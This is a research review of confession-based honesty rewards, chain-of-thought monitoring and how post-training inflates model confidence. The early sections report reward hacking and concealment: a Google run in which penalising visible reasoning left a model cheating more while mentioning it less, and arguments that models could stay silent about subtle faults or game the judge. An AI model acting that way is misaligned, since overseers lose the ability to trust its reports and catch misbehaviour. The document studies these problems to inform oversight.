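### Errors that are hard to verify

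OpenAI argues for confessions on the grounds that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward. A model that cheated can identify how it did so and point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. If a reviewer admits that its patch crashes on an empty list, the judge can run the patch on an empty list to check.

Critics of the method accept this for blatant cheating but not for subtle errors. If the model says "this is fine", the judge can check that only by verifying the original work, which may be no easier than before. One critic supposed that a judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it and marking the confession down. Honesty then succeeds 95% of the time and silence 99.9%, so under the rule for separate rewards, silence has the higher expected reward.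 The model could also confess to a few trivial faults to appear candid.

A related objection is that a model could learn to predict what the judge will accept instead of learning to report what it did, and would earn almost the same reward. The rewards differ only when the judge is wrong, and in those cases predicting the judge earns more. This bias is systematic, so averaging over more training examples would not remove it.

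The researchers reply that admission is the safer choice because a model can't perfectly predict what will get past the judge. They are also looking at giving the judge more computing time than the model, and at heavy penalties for failing to report any tampering or judgement call. A model can flag a doubtful decision without knowing the right answer, so training might make flagging a habit.

The critic who gave the example above suggested a bonus for the worst fault that a model accurately confesses. This would help, but the bonus has to grow as faults get harder to explain. If the judge would understand an honest account only 20% of the time and would almost never notice the fault unaided, the bonus has to be about four times the ordinary reward before honesty earns more than concealment on average. The bonus would also reward exaggeration that the judge believed. Another suggestion is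 to plant subtle faults known to the developers and reward the model for reporting them, but a capable model might learn to recognise the planted ones.

OpenAI's weak-judge experiment leaves this question open because it involved wrong word counts, which are easy to confirm once someone points them out. It shows that honesty can win out even with an easily fooled judge, provided the admission is easy to check. Nobody has yet shown the same for a flawed research conclusion or a questionable software design.

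### A penalty on admissions at Google

Google has an accidental example of the opposite incentive. Its graders penalised a model for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, and in some training they could also see the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

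| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore overstates how much open discussion disappeared, and anyone who judged the training by the model's words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the graders could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

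Penalizing a model for admitting that it cheated can teach it to stop admitting it while it keeps cheating. OpenAI's separate rewards are meant to remove that penalty. Google's run supports the reason for separating the rewards, but it doesn't test whether this works, because it had no confessions and no reward for honesty.

Separating them may not fully isolate the report, either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found in toy environments that penalising a model's final answer for admitting a form of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning, even though the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. Pressure on ordinary answers could affect confessions in the same way, although OpenAI saw no sign of this in the word-count experiment.

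Losing honest reasoning would make misbehavior harder to catch. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch far more reward hacking than one that sees only its actions and outputs. Confessions cannot yet replace that reasoning. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions instead of reasoning, it often did worse, though in many of those tests the monitor had to judge what had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had done something wrong. But confessions work even when a model answers without any written reasoning.

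Other developers have made this mistake too. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function during training, and that also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI has also graded reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, which included evidence that the reasoning had remained useful for monitoring. Exposing reasoning to the reward function therefore does not necessarily have the effect that Google's penalty had. Still, researchers who use written reasoning to find out which defects a model noticed should check whether that reasoning was ever graded in training. If it was, the model may have noticed some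 defects that it learned not to mention.

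## The same models before and after post-training

None of the studies of code-review agents and Claude models compared a released model with its base version. For questions with known answers, such comparisons go back to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which showed that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy and that post-training made the match significantly worse. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested two stages of post-training separately in a small model, LLaMA-7B. They found that SFT made calibration worse and that RLHF on top of it did no significant further harm. Accuracy stayed roughly the same in both studies, so calibration worsened because the models' confidence changed.

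### Confident errors in five pairs of models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the base and released versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 were about people, places and works listed in Wikidata, and the rest came from a trivia collection.

The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.90 and 0.98, its confidence is (0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98)^(1/3) = 0.956. This puts it in the group of answers with at least 95% confidence, even though the model gives the whole answer a probability of only 0.87. They focused on wrong answers in that group because a system that trusts confident answers would accept them.

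The table gives their results from before and after post-training. The third column and the d′ values follow from their counts.

| Model | Wrong answers at 95% or more | Share of answers at 95% or more that were wrong | ECE | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 1.5 → 1.1 | 52% → 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 1.7 → 1.4 | 46% → 38% |
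| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 1.5 → 1.6 | 55% → 46% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 1.4 → 1.5 | 58% → 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 1.6 → 1.5 | 51% → 43% |

Confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold after post-training. In a calibrated model, at most 5% of answers given with at least 95% confidence would be wrong. All five base models met that standard, but none of their released versions did.

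For Llama 3.1 8B, two changes contributed about equally to the sixteenfold increase in wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The released model gave almost four times as many answers at that confidence level (5,592 against 1,444), and the share of those that were wrong was four times as high. The fall in accuracy explains little of the increase, because the total number of wrong answers rose by only about a fifth.

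The d′ column treats 95% confidence as a threshold, like a reviewer's threshold for flagging a patch. After post-training, 49% of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers were above that threshold, up from 11%, as were 4.9% of its wrong answers, up from 0.4%. By this measure, it was no worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it was much more likely to be confident in both. Mistral Nemo shows the same pattern, while Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B also seem to have lost some ability to distinguish the two. These d′ values are rough because confident errors were so rare in the base models that the result depends heavily on the assumed bell curves.

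Requiring more than 95% confidence from a released model improves accuracy only a little. Huang and colleagues took the answers given with at least 95% confidence and discarded the least confident fifth. Accuracy on the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

Asking the model the same question again is even less useful for catching errors than checking its token probabilities. At a typical sampling setting, the released Mistral model repeated its confident errors 68% of the time. Agreement among ten answers to the same question separated its confident right answers from its confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the token probabilities.

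### What the prompt and the answer matching contribute

Huang and colleagues also tested three released models without the chat template. This table gives the number of wrong answers at 95% confidence or more:

| Model | Base | Released, with chat template | Released, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even without the template, the released models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Removing the template eliminated about half of the added errors in Mistral, two-thirds in Qwen3 and 85% in Llama 3, so these counts don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a much smaller template effect on multiple-choice questions, where models have less freedom in how they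 word an answer.

The prompts also differed in more than the template. The base models got an instruction to reply with only the name, followed by two worked examples. With the chat template, the released models got the instruction but no examples. Without it, they got only the question and a space for the answer, according to the paper's appendix, although the paper describes this prompt as identical to the base models' prompt. A model without the instruction may reply in a full sentence, and ordinary words such as "the" or "is" can pull the reply's average probability below 95%. Removing the template may therefore have lowered the count partly by changing how the models worded their answers. Giving every model the same instruction and examples would show how much the weights matter.

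The prompts could also explain some of the lost accuracy. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that, on school mathematics problems, released models beat their base versions when the prompt included worked examples and fell far behind when it did not. The study used different sampling methods for the two kinds of model, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but leaving out the examples can evidently change which model scores higher.

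Output format can have a similar effect. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) examined failures in a task where models fill a gap in a program. Redundant code accounted for 48% of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder's failures and only 10% of the base model's. In some of these cases, the model may have been able to fill the gap correctly but failed because it wrote too much code around it.

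Answer matching probably did not create the confident errors. Huang and colleagues had two annotators check 500 of them, and 493 were real factual mistakes. But the annotators checked only confident answers that the program had marked wrong, so their check doesn't show how many lower-confidence answers were right but unusually worded. Such answers would affect both accuracy and ECE.

The reported fall in accuracy is doubtful. A breakdown by question set in the same paper shows Llama 3.1 8B improving after post-training, from 32% to 43% on the Wikidata questions and from 49% to 62% on trivia. The base model's overall accuracy of 55% is higher than both of its scores in the breakdown, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same run. Confident errors rose steeply in both sets of figures (from 38 to 596 in one and from 23 to 672 in the other). The rise in confident errors is therefore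 well supported, but its exact size and the claim that these models became less accurate are not.

### Confidence at each stage of training

To find out which stage was responsible, Huang and colleagues tested published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Stage | Wrong answers at 95% or more | Share of answers at 95% or more that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
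| After SFT | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% |

Every training stage increased the number of confident errors. SFT caused the largest proportional increase, quadrupling them, and DPO the largest absolute increase. RLVR, the last stage, added more even though it rewards correct answers rather than human approval, so the problem is not specific to preference training. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length does not explain the increase.

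Answer length strongly affects the number of confident errors in the other series tested, which runs from Mistral 7B to the chat model Zephyr. At a 95% threshold, confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. SFT had taught the model to answer in sentences of about ten tokens, which rarely average 95%, so the drop to 13 is weak evidence that the model became less confident. With the threshold at 80%, the SFT version made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

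*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) avoided some of this difficulty by measuring confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording. In the same series, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. So how much SFT harms calibration may depend on the training recipe. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that training on Alpaca, a set of model-written examples with many similar instructions, harmed calibration more than training on the same number of more varied examples written by volunteers.

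Their finding that RLHF did no further harm is harder to reconcile with the increases after DPO. One possible reason is that they ran RLHF with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their SFT experiments, LoRA prevented most of the damage to calibration, so RLHF that updated all the weights might have done more damage.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a related change when it tested whether OLMo 2 models could produce random outcomes with specified frequencies. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. This is consistent with each stage concentrating probability on fewer outputs, though the error doesn't measure calibration.

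### Where the confidence forms

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and calculates its output probabilities from the last one. The "logit lens" applies that calculation to an earlier layer, to see which token (a word or part of a word) the model would have produced if it had stopped there. Huang and colleagues used it to track the margin, the difference in score between the two leading tokens. A margin of 0.3 makes the leading token about 1.3 times as probable as the runner-up, and a margin of 4 makes it about 55 times as probable.

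In Mistral 7B's confident errors, the margin stayed below about 0.3 for the first 85% of the layers and then passed 4 within three layers. The margin followed the same course in the confident right answers and in the base model's few confident errors, so this pattern does not identify a mechanism for overconfidence. The researchers had selected all of these answers for their high final confidence, so a large final margin was inevitable. The analysis shows how late the margin grows, but not why post-training makes it grow for more wrong answers.

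Their probes of Mistral's internal activations are more informative for reviewing. In the middle and late layers, the probes separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.81. The figures were nearly the same for the base model and the model after ten rounds of DPO. DPO apparently did not erase the internal signs of error, even though the model's output confidence hardly reflected them.

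Those signs did not mean the model knew the right answer. When Mistral was confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer typically ranked 42nd among its candidates on Wikidata questions and 6th on trivia. A model could therefore have enough information to flag a claim as doubtful without being able to correct it.

### Limiting what DPO rewards

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the DPO objective. Let m be how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer in a pair than it did before DPO, on a scale that the developer sets. DPO minimises

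loss = −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The pressure to increase m is σ(−m), which is 0.5 when m = 0, 0.12 when m = 2 and 0.02 when m = 4. It never reaches zero, so repeated training can keep widening the gap between the two answers even if the model has no information about the facts in either.

Their modified version puts a ceiling on m:

loss = −ln σ(min(m, M)), where M = 3.8 × e^(−H / ln V)

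Here H is the entropy of the original model's predictions, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, and V is its vocabulary size. The ceiling is 3.8 if the original model was certain (H = 0) and 2.3 if H is half its maximum. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, it stops changing the model, so training stops sooner on questions where the original model was unsure.

The researchers tested this on a released Mistral 7B model that already made 1,615 confident errors:

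| Passes over the training data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, bounded DPO | Accuracy, standard / bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% / 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% / 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% / 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% / 47.6% |

The paper's headline 35% reduction comes after eight passes over the training data. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4% in this model and at most about 11% in others. Bounded DPO mainly stopped prolonged training from doing more damage. It removed few of the confident errors the model had at the start, and it can't prevent those that come from SFT or RLVR.

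The ceiling also limits the model's preference between two training answers, not directly its confidence in later answers. This may be why calibration still got worse under bounded DPO. ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, while the number of confident errors fell. For Qwen3 8B, the ceiling made almost no difference because standard DPO had not produced runaway margins.

### Certainty and ordering in generated code

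Confidence is especially hard to interpret for code because a program can be fluent and still wrong. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) give an example in which a model was about equally confident in two programs. One compares every pair of elements in a list. The other, which fails the task, compares only neighbours.

One study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two code models on 378 short Python tasks, measuring a model's confidence in a program by the average probability of the program's tokens. Tuning made both models more confident in programs that failed. In OpenCoder, average confidence in failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92. Confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount, so confidence did not become detectably better or worse at separating passing programs from failing ones (AUROC 0.52 before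 and 0.51 after).

After tuning, DeepSeek-Coder's confidence was a better guide to which programs passed. Its AUROC before tuning was 0.44, so it tended to be slightly more confident in programs that failed than in programs that passed. Afterwards it was 0.57, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

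Calibration and discrimination can therefore move in opposite directions. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't report ECE for these pairs, so their result shows only that certainty about failures can rise while the ordering improves. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo provide more direct evidence. On factual questions, their ECE rose from about 0.02 to 0.26, while d′ held steady or improved slightly.

Recalibration did little to show which outputs to check, as the same researchers also found for defect predictors in *Beyond Confidence*. Fitting a curve from the tuned DeepSeek-Coder's confidence to its actual pass rate improved its Brier score from 0.300 to 0.224, but assigning every program a confidence of 66%, the model's overall pass rate, would have scored the same.

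Whether a model's most confident answers are more often correct can also depend on the task. For short Python programs it wrote, accepting only the 10% that the tuned CodeLlama was surest of raised the pass rate from 46% to 66%. On a harder benchmark that requires many software libraries, it passed 6.5% of the tasks overall and none of the 10% it was surest of. A team that set a confidence threshold using simple functions could therefore end up selecting failures on realistic ones.

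### Confidence that code is secure

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked three released models to write code for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks and then state how likely the code was to be secure. The results show how overconfident models can be on a question that code reviewers have to answer. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

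The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o-mini's code was secure in only 12% to 15% of cases, and about a third of all its programs were both insecure and rated by the model with at least 80% confidence.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers asked the question. They told the models to assume the code passed its functional tests, but counted any program that failed those tests as insecure. A model could correctly judge that a broken program had no security hole and still look overconfident. Calibration improved when the researchers excluded programs that didn't work.

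The same models did much worse when they had to fix known vulnerabilities in real projects. ECE rose to between 0.70 and 0.73, and 70% to 83% of all patches were insecure even though the model stated at least 80% confidence in them. Siddiq and colleagues give two different sets of ECE figures for the short tasks, but the ECE on real projects is far higher than in either set.

### Matched pairs on finding errors

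A model could get better at reviewing while getting worse at answering questions or writing programs. *CriticBench* (2024) found evidence of this in the Llama family. The RLHF models were weaker than the base models at generating answers to reasoning problems, but consistently better at critiquing and correcting answers.

This agrees with OpenAI's finding that RLHF can produce a good critic, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if training on human approval simply made models lenient. But the comparison covers early Llama models, and RLHF models have normally been through SFT as well, so preference training may not explain the whole advantage. Critique scores also changed with the wording of the prompt when it had no examples, so some of the advantage could come from interpreting a request for a critique correctly, which a base model has had little chance to learn.

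GPT-4's results give some indirect support. In a test where models choose between a true statement and a popular falsehood, the base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5, but it scored much higher after RLHF. Recognising an attractive falsehood is part of reviewing a report. However, OpenAI did not check whether its post-training data included questions from the test, so the model may have already seen some of them.

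The procedure for using a model can also determine whether training appears to help. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) planted errors in operating manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages and tested one model before and after fine-tuning for the task, though this was not alignment training. With one procedure, the detection rate fell from 81% to 65% after fine-tuning, and for weakened safety obligations (such as "must" becoming "should") it fell from 94% to 30%. With another procedure, the same fine-tuning raised the detection of wrong numbers from 26% to 85%.

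## One model trained three ways, and why two of them inflate confidence

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same questions, using SFT for one, GRPO for another and DPO for the third. This design comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method than a before-and-after comparison can. Only SFT brought the model's confidence close to its accuracy.

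### The same questions, three objectives

The researchers took 5,000 training examples for each of seven tasks and trained every copy for 1,600 steps. In four of the tasks the model picks a label, such as the topic of a news article. Its confidence is the probability of the chosen label as a share of the total for all the allowed labels. The other three tasks call for free answers: school mathematics problems, trivia questions, and trivia questions with supporting documents. There the model answered first, and the researchers then asked it whether the answer was correct, "Yes" or "No". Its confidence was

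P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" has 0.15, with the rest on other words, the confidence is 75%. This measure is a form of P(True) and is the part of the experiment closest to reviewing.

The training data included practice at this kind of judging, using right and wrong answers the model had produced. SFT taught the model to reproduce the correct label or verdict, or one of its own solutions that had reached the right answer. GRPO gave 1 point for a right answer or verdict and 0 for a wrong one. DPO trained the model to prefer the answer used in SFT over a wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia answers, over an empty reply.

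SFT on the solutions supplied with the mathematics problems cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while SFT on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

The table gives averages over all seven tasks, except for the last column, which follows from the published results for the three self-judged tasks.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC, self-judged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.822 |
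| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.910 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.851 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.777 |

SFT leads by a wide margin on every measure of confidence. The paper's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" is too strong, because ECE fell under both. GRPO barely changed overall AUROC and made the model somewhat better at judging its own answers. DPO's lower average AUROC comes almost entirely from the mathematics problems, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Only about 6% of the answers to those problems were wrong, so the AUROC there depends on few errors.

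Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. That fits the label tasks but not the trivia questions, as the average confidence and accuracy show:

| | Label tasks: confidence / accuracy | Trivia without documents: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 98% / 82% | 72% / 54% |
| SFT | 88% / 89% | 54% / 53% |
| GRPO | 99% / 86% | 50% / 54% |
| DPO | 99% / 87% | 53% / 53% |

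On trivia, GRPO and DPO barely changed accuracy but brought average confidence down to about the right level. They did this by pushing individual judgments towards 0 or 100%. The GRPO copy gave the half of its answers it rated least likely to be right an average probability of 0.2%, but 24% of them were right. The SFT copy gave its own bottom half an average of 26%, and 19% were right. As a reviewer, the GRPO copy was far too sure of its verdicts, whether it accepted or rejected an answer.

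Extreme confidence also makes it hard to control how often a model checks its answers. The researchers had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% raised the share of lookups only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change raised it from 2% to 84%. When both models looked up about a fifth of the questions, their gains in accuracy were similar (8.3 percentage points after SFT and 7.9 before). The main benefit of SFT here was control over the lookup rate, which would also matter to a team deciding how many of a reviewer's verdicts to recheck.

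### Matching frequencies and chasing reward

Suppose a reviewer can't tell apart the patches in some group, and 70% of them are defective. Let q be the probability it gives to "defective". SFT on the correct labels minimises the average of the negative log probability:

loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of the loss, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 1.39 at q = 0.99. A model minimizes this loss by matching the frequencies in its training data.

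Now give the reviewer 1 point for each right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, where the reviewer always answers "defective" and earns 0.70 on average. A reviewer with calibrated probabilities gives that verdict 70% of the time and earns only 0.58.

Pretraining uses the same loss as SFT. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why this should leave a base model roughly calibrated. If the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability appear, as a group, more often or less often in its output than in the training text, then scaling their probabilities by a single factor would lower the loss. No such mismatch can remain at a minimum of the loss. The proof covers only one threshold, so its guarantee is weaker than a low ECE.

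Developers who train on reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Call the starting (reference) probabilities π_ref, the new ones π, the reward r, and the strength of the penalty β. The training objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

over all possible answers y. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each π(y) has to equal the same constant λ at the maximum:

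r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β = λ

Solving for π(y) and choosing the constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, credit this result to the paper that introduced DPO. For two verdicts A and B, Z cancels:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp[(r(A) − r(B))/β]

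Suppose a model starts at 60% for "defective" and 40% for "sound", the reward for "defective" is higher by 0.5, and β is 0.1. Training raises the odds of "defective" from 1.5 to 1.5 × e⁵ ≈ 223, which is a probability of 99.6%. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of evidence. The model's confidence rises as much as if it had been given evidence 148 times more likely to appear in a defective patch than in a sound one, although training gave it no new information about the patch.

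In the standard model of human preferences, a reward gap of 0.5 means that people prefer the higher-reward answer in 62% of comparisons. So a mild human preference was enough to turn the model's mild initial leaning into near certainty. DPO has the same effect. If people prefer A to B in a share s of comparisons, its loss is lowest when training has added ln[s/(1 − s)]/β to the log odds of A. With s = 62% and β = 0.1, the increase is again about 5.

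Rewarding only correct verdicts also inflates confidence. If the model's 60% probability for "defective" is accurate, that verdict earns 0.6 points on average and "sound" earns 0.4. With the same β, this gap of 0.2 raises the 60% to 92%. A probability of 40% falls to 8%, and 50% doesn't change. In this idealised case, ECE gets worse, but AUROC stays the same because the probabilities keep their order.

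### What the derivation leaves open

These results describe the optimum for a model flexible enough to reach it. Real training stops earlier, and GRPO and similar methods also limit the size of each update. Xie and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001 in their GRPO run. By the formula, a penalty that small would make even tiny differences in expected reward decisive, but 1,600 steps may not have taken the model that far. They don't derive the formula in their paper, but argue in words that an answer with a slight advantage gains probability with each update until it is nearly certain.

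The measurements are consistent with this argument, since the reward-trained copies gave mostly extreme probabilities and their AUROC changed much less than it did under SFT. But Qwen3-4B had been through GRPO before the experiment, and its confidence was already extreme. The study had no checkpoint from before that training. The study is therefore good evidence that SFT after reinforcement learning can undo extreme confidence, and weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused it.

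*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. GRPO training on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on a 2024 competition from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though the model became more accurate. Qwen3-8B, too, had already been through some post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* found a rise in confident errors at the RLVR stage of a different model, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on one model family.

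### Reward models that prefer high confidence

The formula describes what happens once one answer earns more reward than another. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reward itself favours confidence. They took pairs of good and bad answers from a standard test set and attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. Then they compared the scores a reward model gave the same answer with a high number (7 to 10) and with a low one (0 to 3).

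One widely available reward model preferred the high number on 97% of the good answers, which is reasonable, but also on 87% of the bad ones. When the good answer had a low number and the bad one a high number, it preferred the bad answer 59% of the time, compared with 8% when neither had a number. A model trained with DPO, which can also act as a reward model, had a weaker bias, preferring the high number about 60% of the time whether the answer was good or bad.

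To fix this, the researchers trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. For one reward model, this reduced the preference for high confidence on bad answers from 94% to 38%. They then ran PPO on the same prompts with the original and corrected reward models. Across two language models, six question sets and two prompt styles, the corrected reward model gave a lower ECE in all 24 comparisons. On a set of common-sense questions, for example, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.121 with the corrected reward model and 0.222 with the original.

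Only the reward model differed, so this is a controlled test of the cause. However, it applies to training in which the model is asked to state its confidence, which is rare in ordinary RLHF. The researchers also ran ordinary PPO without such requests and concluded that it made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Compared with the SFT model they started from, ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13. They did not test hedges such as "I think" or "probably", which are more common in real answers than numerical confidence ratings.

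A second remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. It scores the answer with the stated confidence removed, then compares the score with a running average. High confidence increases the reward for an above-average answer and reduces it for a below-average one. Both remedies assume that a high-scoring answer is right. If the reward model favors persuasive wrong answers, as human evaluators did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, both remedies would train the model to be confident in those answers. Stated confidence also remained a poor guide to which answers to check. With the corrected reward model, its AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66.

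### Preference collapse

Even a perfect reward model would not solve the problem. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the first has a slightly higher reward, and a model that only maximises reward will give it every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the near-disappearance of the minority answer "preference collapse".

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces the problem but adds another bias. At a penalty strength of β = 1, if the starting model gives an answer 60% probability and people prefer that answer 62% of the time, the trained model gives it 71%, because the formula multiplies the two sets of odds. In experiments with two small models, the starting model often gave one of two responses nearly all the probability, possibly because longer responses have much lower probabilities. An initial bias that strong can outweigh the raters' preferences.

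To fix this, the researchers replaced the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability, −ln π(y). The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. The first version made one model write gibberish, so the researchers applied the bonus only to responses to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in one model and 41% in the other.

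A reviewer's confidence, however, should match the chance that its verdict is right. If 70% of raters wrongly approve a patch, a model that matches their preferences perfectly will assign a 70% probability to approving it. Such a model's verdicts are calibrated only where the share of people who hold an opinion equals the chance that the opinion is right.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, link preference collapse to confidence more directly. They propose that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses will do the same with the options in a multiple-choice question. Four models trained with RLHF or DPO were overconfident on exam questions, with an ECE between 0.142 and 0.201. Fine-tuning each model on 3,000 questions with the correct letter as the answer reduced ECE to between 0.024 and 0.065.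 In the DPO version of Tülu 3, ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.024, while accuracy rose from 62% to 64%. Temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's probabilities by one factor, reduced that model's ECE only to 0.113.

The remedy works on these questions, but its success doesn't confirm the proposed cause because, by the likelihood argument, training on correct letters should improve calibration whatever made the model overconfident. A more direct test would measure preference collapse in each model and check whether the models with the most collapse were also the most overconfident.

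### Grading that pays for guesses

Rewards and benchmarks usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes. They published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

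"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. These included SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's patch passes a project's tests. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer with made-up details. Training a model to do well on these benchmarks, or using the same kind of score as a reward, encourages it to bluff.

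Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, and a reviewer that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by giving a verdict. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and the same reviewer should abstain, because a verdict would lose it 1 point on average. Ordinary grading corresponds to a target of 0, and Anthropic's net score for factual questions to a target of 50%.

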